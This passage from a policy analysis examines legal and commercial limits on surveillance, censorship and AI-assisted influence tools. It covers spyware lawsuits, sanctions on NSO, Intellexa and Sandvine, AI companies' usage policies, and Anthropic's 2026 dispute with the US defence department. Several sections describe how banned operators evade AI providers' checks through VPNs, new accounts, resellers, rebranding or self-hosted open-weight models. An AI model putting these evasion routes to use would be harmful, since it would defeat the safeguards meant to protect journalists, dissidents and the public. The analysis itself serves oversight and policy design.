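Another case shows how a monitoring company might avoid the same result. In January 2024, a judge ruled that Bright Data, an Israeli company, hadn't broken Meta's terms because it collected public data without logging in. MediaPost's *Meta Abandons Lawsuit Against Bright Data Over Scraping* reports that Meta then dropped its case and gave up its right to appeal, although most other decisions on scraping had gone differently. The maker of Product B, the police monitoring system, could use this defence wherever the system needed no account. But many social networks show little to visitors who haven't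 logged in, so the maker may have to choose between collecting less data and risking a lawsuit.

### How the theories fit the four products

The table compares the main theories. It assumes that the plaintiff or prosecutor can identify the company and bring it before a court.

| Theory and example | A: moderation classifier | B: police monitoring system | C: persona-management system | D: general-purpose model |
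|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud (*WhatsApp v. NSO*) | No, the network runs it on its own posts | Unlikely if it reads open pages | Possible if it gets around a platform's blocks | Unlikely against the provider |
| Breach of platform terms (*Meta v. Voyager*) | No | Yes, if it uses fake accounts | Yes | Usually only by the customer |
| Complicity in abuse (Amesys, Cisco) | Only with strong evidence of customisation | Possible in some countries | Difficult unless the posts assist a serious crime | Difficult without specific knowledge |
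| Unlicensed export (FinFisher) | Only if a buyer-based or other control applies | If a control applies | Only if a buyer-based or other control applies | Depends on delivery and the control |

Breach of terms is easily the best fit for Product C. The platform doesn't have to prove that the posts were false or changed anyone's mind, because the fake accounts themselves violate its terms. Doublespeed would be a natural defendant, because it sells such accounts openly in a country where platforms regularly sue.

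A claim by someone the propaganda had harmed would be much harder to win. Suppose a firm invents two hundred residents to campaign against a wind farm, and the town council rejects it by one vote. The developer would have to show that the posts changed a councillor's vote, and that honest objections about noise or birds wouldn't have done so. Residents who read the posts might each have lost a little trust, but courts rarely award damages for that. A platform can avoid this problem by suing over violations of its own rules and the costs it incurred.

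But the same theory leaves enforcement to the platform. A platform that profits from fake engagement may not sue, and one under government control is even less likely to sue the government's contractor. The theory would not apply to Product A at all if the censor owned the platform, because there would be no outside platform whose terms the product could break.

Customisation is the best route to A and B. A classifier's training data could help prove in court what its maker knew. But if a model instead reads a policy that the customer wrote, the seller might have no such evidence to hand over.

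### The defendants' arguments

Vendors often argue that they sell neutral tools and that customers alone are responsible for misusing them. The argument is strong for Product D, which has far more harmless uses than harmful ones. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social networks had aided an Islamic State attack by carrying the group's posts and failing to remove them. General knowledge that some users were terrorists wasn't enough to make the companies liable. An AI company would be in a weaker position if it had received a detailed warning about one customer and then helped that customer improve a system for finding dissidents.

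Companies also defend themselves by pointing to their customers. According to Courthouse News, NSO says it sells only to legitimate police and intelligence agencies vetted by Israel's defence ministry, for use against terrorists and criminals. Courts refused to grant NSO immunity on this basis. Yet government clients can still protect a vendor indirectly. The Supreme Court stopped the case against Cisco partly because of concern about judging foreign governments. Britain allows claims against the governments themselves, which answers part of this concern, but only for certain injuries.

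Free speech is a stronger defence for influence tools than for spyware, because propaganda is often political speech, while hacking a stranger's phone can't plausibly be defended as expressing an opinion. American law also protects some anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had distributed unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An influence firm could argue that the same protection covers the fake residents it invents, although the woman in that case did not pose as many different people.

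The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, so it doesn't oblige a private platform to host fake accounts. But reading platform terms broadly could also hurt people who investigate propaganda. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the site for research critical of it. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A researcher who creates fake accounts to study an influence operation may break the same terms as the firm running it, usually with much less money for lawyers.

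## Do sanctions, trade listings and purchasing rules change what vendors do?

A government can put a spyware company on a trade blacklist, freeze its owners' assets or refuse to buy its products without waiting for a trial, while a platform that sues the company can wait years for a judgment. The government could use the same measures against the maker of a persona-management system.

Suppose a spyware company in Cyprus wants servers from a manufacturer in Texas, a loan from a bank in New York and a contract with the FBI. If the US Commerce Department puts the company on the Entity List, the manufacturer needs a licence to send the servers. The bank can generally still lend, and Americans can still buy from the company. If the Treasury imposes financial sanctions instead, both the sale and the loan become illegal, and the company loses access to any money it keeps in the United States. A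 purchasing rule affects only the FBI contract.

The American purchasing rule dates from March 2023, when President Biden ordered federal agencies not to use commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported in May that the Trump administration had no plans to rescind the order. But the order doesn't ban all spyware. In August 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The Biden administration had paused the contract for review. The order also covers only software that breaks into devices, so it wouldn't stop a federal agency from buying Product B, the police monitoring system.

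A purchasing rule can still influence a vendor that hopes to win American contracts. According to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*, NSO cited that hope when it argued against the court order protecting WhatsApp's users.

### NSO, Candiru and Intellexa

The Commerce Department listed NSO and a smaller Israeli spyware company, Candiru, in November 2021. Cheslow (2022), in *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO*, reported that NSO was already deep in debt before journalists revealed the abuse of Pegasus that summer. After the listing, NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt, according to The Record.

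CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reports that a group of American investors agreed in October 2025 to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. A 2019 buyout had valued it at about $1 billion. The listing probably explains a good part of this fall in value, but the debt, the scandal and the lawsuits would have hurt NSO anyway. The company also survived, and CTech notes that its finances reportedly stabilised after years of losses.

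The listing gave NSO a strong reason to seek American approval. The company appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the sale to Americans would help get NSO off the list.

It's less clear that the listing made NSO more careful about its customers. Cheslow describes court papers from early 2022 that revealed a dispute inside the company over whether to keep selling to autocrats to stay in business. A blacklisted company loses its more respectable customers first, so those who remain may well be worse. When WhatsApp accused NSO of new targeting in June 2026, a researcher quoted in The Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) said that NSO was itself making the case for keeping it under sanctions. A judge later declined to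 hold NSO in contempt over those allegations.

The US government went further against Intellexa, the maker of Predator. The Commerce Department listed Intellexa and its affiliate Cytrox in July 2023, naming companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. In March and September 2024, the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several other people and companies. These were the first American sanctions over the misuse of spyware.

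The Treasury partly reversed its Predator spyware sanctions at the end of 2025 by removing three people from the list, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026). An official told reporters that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Two months later, one of them, Sara Hamou, was among the four defendants convicted in Athens over the Greek surveillance scandal. The conviction concerned earlier conduct, so it doesn't contradict the official's explanation.

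In December 2025, Google's security researchers reported that Intellexa itself was still attacking phones through flaws that the phones' makers didn't know about. A group with companies in several countries can move contracts and staff among them, and governments have to name each new company in turn. Candiru has also changed its registered name several times. In 2025, the Israeli press reported that an American investment fund was buying Candiru's business through a new company that wasn't on the list.

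*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council think tank, mapped 435 companies, investors and people connected with the spyware market in 42 countries. An update a year later counted 561 in 46 countries and raised the number of known American investors from 11 to 31. The figures show that several years of listings and sanctions had not driven American investors out of the market. They don't prove that the market grew, because much of the increase may come from better research.

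### Sandvine gives up 56 countries

Sandvine, a Canadian company, is the closest of these cases to AI moderation tools because its product filtered internet traffic. Its main technology, deep packet inspection, lets an internet provider see what kind of traffic is crossing its network. The provider might use this to give video calls priority over large downloads or to stop malware, but a government can use the same equipment to block a news site.

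In 2018, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone was using Sandvine equipment to put malware on computers in Turkey. CTV News' *Waterloo, Ont. tech company blacklisted by U.S. Commerce Department* reports that in 2023 the group also identified Sandvine equipment in an attempt to infect an Egyptian opposition politician's phone with spyware.

The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 for enabling web monitoring and censorship and for its connection with spyware. It could do this without deciding whether a traffic filter was a surveillance item. The effects came quickly. CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* explains that officials would probably have refused any licence to send Sandvine US technology. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Microsoft,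 Zoom and Salesforce cut ties with the company. According to Insolvency Insider, the listing restricted access to hardware and software critical to Sandvine's core business.

That September, the company, now called AppLogic Networks, announced a new strategy, which it still publishes. It would leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. It had already left 32 and would leave another 24. It would stop serving the Egyptian government on 31 March 2025, and its other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries by the end of that year. It promised to give 1% of profits to digital rights groups, and admitted that governments had misused its products and that its earlier response had been insufficient.

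The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List in October 2024, only eight months after adding it. Officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). The Bureau presented the case as evidence that a listing can change a company's behaviour and promised to keep monitoring Sandvine.

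The changes were expensive. Two weeks after its removal, Sandvine sought protection from its creditors, whom it owed $431.8 million. *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue* (McIntyre, 2024) reported that the company expected its revenue to fall to half its 2023 level. Court documents cited in CTV News' *Waterloo, Ont. tech company Sandvine granted court order* show that about 45% of its 2023 revenue came from countries it had left or was leaving. Most of the expected loss therefore seems to have come from giving up those customers, which suggests that the reforms were more than public relations.

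### Did Sandvine keep its promises?

Digital rights groups objected to the early removal. Access Now welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* (2024) but argued that the government shouldn't remove companies based on promises in a press release. It wanted a probation period with public reports and automatic relisting for companies that failed to comply. Ron Deibert, director of The Citizen Lab, said at the time that Sandvine equipment was still running in several "very problematic countries" and would probably stay there for a while.

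The company became AppLogic Networks in March 2025. In January 2026, AppLogic said that its predecessor, which still existed as a separate company, had finished leaving more than 20 non-democracies on 31 December, as promised. Nobody outside the company and the US government seems to have been able to check this fully. In February, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), independent news sites and ten rights organisations wrote to the company asking for documents proving that it had left Egypt completely (CPJ, 2026).

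AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business in Egypt or owned any hardware there. But Egyptian internet providers may still own working equipment that they bought earlier. In Access Now's *From Sandvine to AppLogic Networks* (2026), campaigners also complained that the company hadn't compensated anyone harmed by its products or consulted Egyptian groups. AppLogic Networks disputes part of this account, saying that it repeatedly tried to talk to Access Now and that Access Now cancelled a meeting the company was due to have with another signatory.

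| Promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave 56 countries | The company says it has, and reports to the US government; no public proof |
| Give 1% of profits to rights groups | It says it has made one donation, without naming the recipient |
| Check customers before sales | It says it has turned down some sales |
| Consult rights groups | It joined the Global Network Initiative, but Egyptian groups say it ignored them |

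The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together companies, investors, academics and rights groups to promote free expression and privacy. AppLogic Networks became a full member in November 2026 after a year as an observer (*GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*, 2026). Members undergo periodic independent assessments, which may eventually provide better evidence of the company's conduct than its own announcements.

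The company now also requires a separate licence for the features most open to misuse, including blocking and redirecting traffic. A company selling a moderation classifier could similarly charge separately for the ability to write new policies and control access to it.

Sandvine's former customers may have continued censoring even if the company kept every promise about leaving. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site that is itself blocked, reports that Egypt has blocked at least 630 websites and continued to block independent news sites after the announced withdrawal. This doesn't prove that Sandvine's equipment is responsible. The company says in its defence that redirecting traffic is a standard capability in the industry. If that's true, a government can also find another supplier.

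Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces Pakistan's first national web filter, installed in 2018, to Sandvine technology. Sandvine left the country in 2023, before the United States listed it, and China's Geedge Networks built a replacement. According to slides summarising Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*, an early version of the new system reused Sandvine equipment. The company responded that any such hardware was off-the-shelf and had no special capabilities.

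In September 2026, the Russian company VAS Experts told CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, that it had replaced Sandvine's system at an Asian mobile operator with more than 3 million subscribers. The operator began looking for a replacement when support for Sandvine's product ended. It wanted records of customers' data use, and nothing in the announcement indicates that it planned to censor anyone. Still, the case shows how quickly a competitor can take over a customer, and a Russian vendor has much less reason than Sandvine to care about an American blacklist.

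### Sanctions on influence operators

Governments have also sanctioned organisations that run influence operations. Many of the measures concern the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the Doppelganger campaign, which copied the websites of real newspapers and filled the copies with false articles.

| Date | Government | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU | Social Design Agency and its partner Structura |
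| March 2024 | US | The same two companies and their founders |
| October 2024 | UK | The two companies, a Russian non-profit and three senior figures |
| December 2024 | US | Center for Geopolitical Expertise, Moscow |
| May 2025 | EU | Stark Industries, a web-hosting company |
| December 2025 | UK | Rybar and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise |
| December 2025 | EU | John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, among others |

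The US Treasury's action against the Center for Geopolitical Expertise is the clearest case of sanctions against AI-generated propaganda. The Treasury said the center had built its own server for generative AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked its work. Russian military intelligence helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites.

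Sanctions could take little away from such an operation, which had a Russian sponsor and its own computer and could download open-weight models for free. Dougan, whom Western officials and researchers connect with the Center, runs CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that used modified Llama models. Recorded Future found that CopyCop created at least 200 new sites between March and September 2025, after the American sanctions.

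Doppelganger also continued, and researchers found it spreading stories about Germany's election in February 2025, a year and a half after the EU imposed sanctions. It still needed some Western services, and stricter enforcement there might have helped. A January 2025 study by Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics estimated that Meta had earned at least $338,000 from the Social Design Agency's political advertisements since the sanctions began. If Meta had refused those payments, the agency would have lost part of its audience, which it couldn't have replaced by generating more text with a language model.

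Suppliers can evade sanctions. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries, accusing it of hosting Russian information operations and cyberattacks. Shortly before the sanctions took effect, Stark began moving its business to a new brand and a Dutch company, according to Recorded Future and the security journalist Brian Krebs. That September, Krebs reported that the network was still operating.

Sandvine was much more exposed to Western pressure than the Social Design Agency. It had American owners, suppliers and business partners, and its managers wanted to keep selling in Western countries. The Social Design Agency worked for the Russian state, so sanctions could embarrass its managers and stop them travelling to Europe, but didn't threaten its main source of income. A commercial operator such as Team Jorge would have more to lose because it needs banks, travel and a steady supply of foreign customers.

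Chinese vendors fall somewhere between these cases. GoLaxy's customers are probably Chinese state bodies, which wouldn't drop it over an American listing. But Geedge's system in Pakistan includes equipment from Niagara Networks, an American company, according to Amnesty's slides. A listing could deny Geedge such equipment, at least until it found substitutes. The Entity List wouldn't affect Doublespeed, which is American, because the list is for foreign parties.

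A listing could also reach firms that sell services but export no software. In September 2026, US lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary to list Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, according to posts under Techdirt's *entity list* tag. A foreign influence-for-hire firm could face the same measure if it relied on American technology, though its use of a hosted model might not count as an export. Financial sanctions would avoid that problem because they cover services as well as goods.

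### Who decides what counts as abuse?

Sanctions are attractive because they can be imposed quickly, but this also makes them dangerous for political speech. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, whom it accused of spreading pro-Russian propaganda. Baud had published under his own name, and no court had convicted him. The measures froze his assets and barred him from travelling through the EU, so they affected him far more severely than they would affect a propagandist in Moscow with no European bank account.

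In the same month, the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans who advocated content moderation, accusing them of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued. European governments were using similar travel restrictions against people they accused of propaganda.

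Officials have to publish their reasons for sanctions, and targets can ask for reconsideration or go to court. These are real safeguards, but targets are punished before they can use them. Limiting these measures to conduct such as running fake accounts or hiding a foreign sponsor would help, because investigators can document both without judging anyone's opinions.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together over commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025. Bromley and Brockmann list 27 states that have endorsed the code, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and also Greece and Hungary, where governments have faced spyware scandals. Israel, which has more spyware makers than most of these countries, isn't on the list.

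The code is voluntary and non-binding, and states face no penalty for ignoring it. Its supporters promise to use export controls "where applicable" and to explore improvements to their rules, which lets a reluctant government do little. However, Bromley and Maletta calculate that 68% of the companies making surveillance tools are based in the 43 states that have made some commitment to use export controls against the misuse of those tools. If those governments kept their promises, they would affect most known vendors.

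France and Britain have also consulted companies about good practice for the industry. In March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann published their guide to help governments apply the code, with funding from the British Foreign Office. It recommends ways to tell exporters about their obligations but creates no duties for vendors.

The code doesn't define the tools it covers. Officials involved in the process have said they are concentrating on spyware, hacking services, and software flaws and the code that exploits them. Bromley and Brockmann suggest a broader reading that would include other tools that support the deployment of spyware. Under that reading, a persona-management system might qualify if its fake accounts befriended journalists and sent them infected links, but it would not if they only posted propaganda. The code could therefore apply to Team Jorge's email hacking but not to its running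 of 30,000 fake profiles.

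## Can AI companies enforce limits on use themselves?

The Pall Mall code leaves vendors largely free to set their own standards, and the big AI companies have done so in the terms their customers accept. These terms work much like an end-use licence, with the company in place of the licensing office. They also directly address fake accounts and censorship, which no control-list entry does.

### From sign-up to ban

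If the Lisbon firm that runs Product C, the persona-management system, wanted a hosted model to write its posts, it would first have to accept a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to run "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" that mislead people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held. It also forbids them to build or sell tools for this purpose, so the firm would violate the policy even before it posted anything.

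The AI company then checks who the customer is and where it is. Customers can easily evade location checks with a VPN. In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test that excludes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore loses access even if all its staff work there. That year, OpenAI also began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. These checks work best on a business that signs up under its own name. The Lisbon firm would pass both, and the ownership test doesn't apply to a police officer in China who uses a personal account.

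Once the firm starts work, the AI company's automated systems scan its requests and staff review some of them. If the firm asked for forty complaints about a wind farm, each in a different voice, and then for code to log in to forty accounts, the requests would look suspicious. A licensing officer who approved the sale months earlier would not see them.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Its rules bar banned customers from returning through a new account and bar others from giving them access. The company may also publish its findings or share them with other companies, which is how OpenAI recognised the influence-for-hire operator that Anthropic had caught.

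### What the companies forbid

The rules differ more than their similar tone suggests. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Bans "sockpuppets, astroturfing, fake reviews, or bots that claim to be human" | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and all political campaigning | Bans deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" |
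| Surveillance | Bans tracking a person's "online activities, communications, or associations" without consent | Bans profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits | Bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Censorship | Bans finding content "to censor on behalf of a government organization" | No rule that names it, but a ban on interfering with human rights | No rule that names it |
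| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments | Case-by-case approval, including for police and security agencies | Scientific, educational and other uses with "substantial benefits to the public" |

OpenAI's ban on campaigning covers honest speech as well as deception. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as mass-produced messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A residents' group that openly used ChatGPT to write hundreds of personalised letters about a wind-farm referendum would probably break this rule. Anthropic also had a broad ban until 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive and disruptive uses. The narrower rule is closer to the definition of an influence operation, but to enforce it the company must find out who is really speaking.

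Anthropic's censorship rule has a similar difficulty. It exempts content moderation, so a private social network could build Product A, the moderation classifier, on Claude, but couldn't use Claude to find posts that a ministry wanted removed. This distinction makes much more sense than a technical one, because the software is identical in both cases. But the network's instructions to the model don't have to mention the ministry. If the state owns the network, even its staff may struggle to tell moderation from censorship.

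The companies differ most on Product B, the police monitoring system. Anthropic's general policy bans monitoring in law enforcement investigations, so the product's maker would need a special contract. OpenAI requires "review and approval" for any police, security or intelligence use, which is the closest these policies come to a state licence.

Some companies also loosen safeguards for customers they have vetted. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI has given selected American and allied government partners access to a model called GPT-Rosalind for work on public health and biodefence. None of these programmes is meant for researchers who study propaganda, although those researchers may need a model to write realistic samples for testing a detector. A similar programme could let them generate these samples without giving everyone the same capability.

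### Compared with a state licence

| | AI company | Licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's own staff and automated systems | Officials, sometimes from several departments |
| Evidence | Requests, answers, account and payment details | The application, the contract and any intelligence on the buyer |
| Timing | Mostly during use, with prior approval for some customers | Before export, with occasional checks afterwards |
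| Appeal | To the same company | To officials under published rules |
| Public record | Cases the company chooses to publish | Mostly totals that don't identify the buyer |

The company has far better evidence, but it also earns money from the customers it judges. It can lose a large contract by being strict, and outsiders may never learn that it was lenient. Someone the company bans by mistake can't appeal to an independent body unless a court will hear the case.

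The company can also change the rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI's record of its own policy changes shows. In February 2021, OpenAI told developers that they couldn't build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts, and it reviewed applications before launch. In October 2022, it let developers launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register, relying on monitoring instead. In October 2026, it announced the approval requirement for police and security uses. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each change, but no parliament or regulator had to agree to any of them.

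A company's limits can also fail when customers reach its models through a reseller. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used the company's models in 2023 while OpenAI's rules barred military use. The Pentagon had access through Microsoft, whose version of the service had different policies. OpenAI now requires businesses to get approval before giving others direct access to its models, but not before building a model into a product.

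### When the customer is the US government

The limits are hardest to enforce against a powerful government, as Anthropic found in a 2026 dispute with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically and couldn't see directly how the defence department used the model. The government version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company had therefore lost its main advantage over a licensing office and could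 rely only on a promise in a contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Product B is an example of how AI changes what existing law allows in practice. A police officer has always been able to read one person's public posts, but no force had enough officers to read everyone's. A contract for all lawful uses would let a machine do so unless the law forbade it.

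The department argued that decisions about lawful military operations belonged to the government. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Officials also feared that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards. They said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made them worry that the software might stop working. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the related argument that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

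Both sides have a point about accountability. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, who could replace their two limits with different ones at any time. But a government that wants to monitor its own citizens has an obvious interest in interpreting the law to allow it, and it can keep much of what it does secret.

Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. In March, the department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

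### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied one of the two laws. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin pointed out that only days before the ban, Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

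A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a back door, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

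Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception because the statute puts it beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own terms isn't a saboteur. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

The two rulings concern separate designations, so one designation is void and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three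 major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published by OpenAI, lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses it rules out. After protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first version "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced stronger wording. The new wording, quoted by EFF, a US digital rights group that criticised the change, bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. If that last condition limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, the clause adds little to the law. The word "intentionally" could also excuse an agency that gathered Americans' posts while looking for something else.

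OpenAI's principles for government work go further on paper. They rule out retaliation against people for exercising their rights and call for officials with the authority and access to oversee high-risk uses. But their ban on mass domestic surveillance protects only people within a government's own jurisdiction. The ban would not cover an agency that sorted the public posts of everyone in another country, although the company could object on other grounds.

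The dispute suggests that, for makers of monitoring and moderation tools, enforcement depends heavily on who the customer is. Anthropic could cut off Mali's government and lose little. When it refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost a contract worth up to $200 million and access to the wider defence supply chain. A smaller company with one or two large government clients would probably find it much harder to refuse.

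### What became of spyware vendors' promises

Spyware companies promised to vet their customers long before AI companies did. Hacking Team, an Italian firm, published a customer policy that said it would review sales for human rights risks. In 2015, hackers leaked its internal files, which included a €480,000 invoice to Sudan's intelligence service.

NSO adopted a human rights policy in 2019. In June 2021 it reported that it had cut off five customers since 2016 and turned down more than $300 million in possible sales. These claims may well be true, but less than three weeks later journalists began publishing the Pegasus revelations, which showed that NSO had still accepted some very bad buyers.

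Paragon presented itself as a more careful company that sold only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 users, including journalists. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, where several of the targets lived. Paragon later said it had offered to help find out whether someone had used its system against an Italian journalist, and that the government had declined. Italian officials were unwilling to let a private company examine their intelligence records.

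Outsiders exposed the problem in all three cases. AI companies are better placed to discover abuse themselves, because customers of a hosted model send every request to the company's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many cases that nobody else knew about. But Anthropic's position with Claude Gov was close to Paragon's with Italy, because neither company could look inside a government's system to check whether the customer had kept its word.

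### Does a ban stop an operation?

A ban rarely seems to end a determined operation. Stop News was using ChatGPT again a year after OpenAI first banned it, and Mali's government moved its platform to models it could run itself. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes an X account that posted a cartoon made by one banned group, as well as images already shared by fake accounts from another operation, which OpenAI had exposed in October 2025. OpenAI thought this was too little evidence to prove that the two operations were connected, which shows how difficult it is to count returning users.

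A ban can still delay operators, who have to find another account or model and may have to rebuild software that depended on the old one. The disruption is smaller if they were already using several models. OpenAI has noted that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so a group that used ChatGPT for editing might lose that ability but still translate text and generate images with other models.

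Publishing details of an operation may harm it more than the ban itself, because it gives platforms and journalists names, hashtags and habits to look for. But the effect is hard to isolate. In the June case, X appeared to have suspended a set of fake accounts attacking OpenAI without relying on OpenAI's findings, so it would be wrong to credit OpenAI with removing them.

How much a ban achieves depends largely on how soon the company notices an operation and how soon the operators return. In a simple model, the share of time they have access is the number of days before detection divided by the length of the whole cycle. Two invented operations show the difference:

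- Caught after 10 days, back after 20: 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 33% of the time
- Caught after 60 days, back after 5: 60 ÷ (60 + 5) = 92% of the time

The company could report a ban every time in both cases, but it would barely trouble the second operation. The number of banned accounts therefore says little about effectiveness. More useful figures would include:

- the time between an operation's first clear violation and its ban
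- the share of banned operations that return within three or six months
- the number of posts an operation publishes before and after a ban, whatever model it uses
- the share of bans that the company reverses on appeal
- the number of exceptions it grants to governments, and for what purposes

Companies could estimate some of what they miss by comparing lists of the influence operations they have found. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each found 20 operations and 10 appeared on both lists, they would probably have found most of those active on both services. If only one appeared on both lists, many more would probably remain undetected. The method works badly if some operations are much easier to find than others, or if one company has already told the other what to look for.

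An outside auditor would also need to examine a random sample of accounts, including ones the company had cleared. Otherwise, the company would be measuring its performance using only the cases it had found.

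## Could a new control be written without harming detection and moderation?

AI companies write their own limits and mostly check their own compliance, so a government may want a rule that doesn't rely on the companies. Its drafters would have to choose what triggers the licence requirement, such as something the software can do, a particular kind of finished system, or a buyer with a harmful purpose.

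According to *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology* (Bromley, 2017), before Wassenaar members add an item to the dual-use list, they are supposed to ask whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether they can describe it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. The same questions are a fair test of any entry on AI tools.

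### Controlling an ability

The simplest entry would describe what the software does:

> **Illustrative wording:** Software, including trained models, that can classify text by political topic or opinion, or generate text on political subjects.

Products B, C and D can all do at least one of these things, as can any version of Product A, the moderation classifier, that applies a policy supplied by the customer. But the entry would also cover a newspaper's comment filter and the program a polling firm uses to sort survey answers. A researcher in Athens would need a licence to send an unpublished propaganda detector to a colleague in Nairobi. Published software is generally exempt, so a ministry could download an open-weight model without a licence and use it to find its critics.

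The word "can" leaves a seller almost no way to avoid the control by redesigning the product, but only because it covers nearly every language model. If the drafters replaced it with "specially designed to", the seller could avoid the control by shipping a classifier with no political categories and letting the customer type them in.

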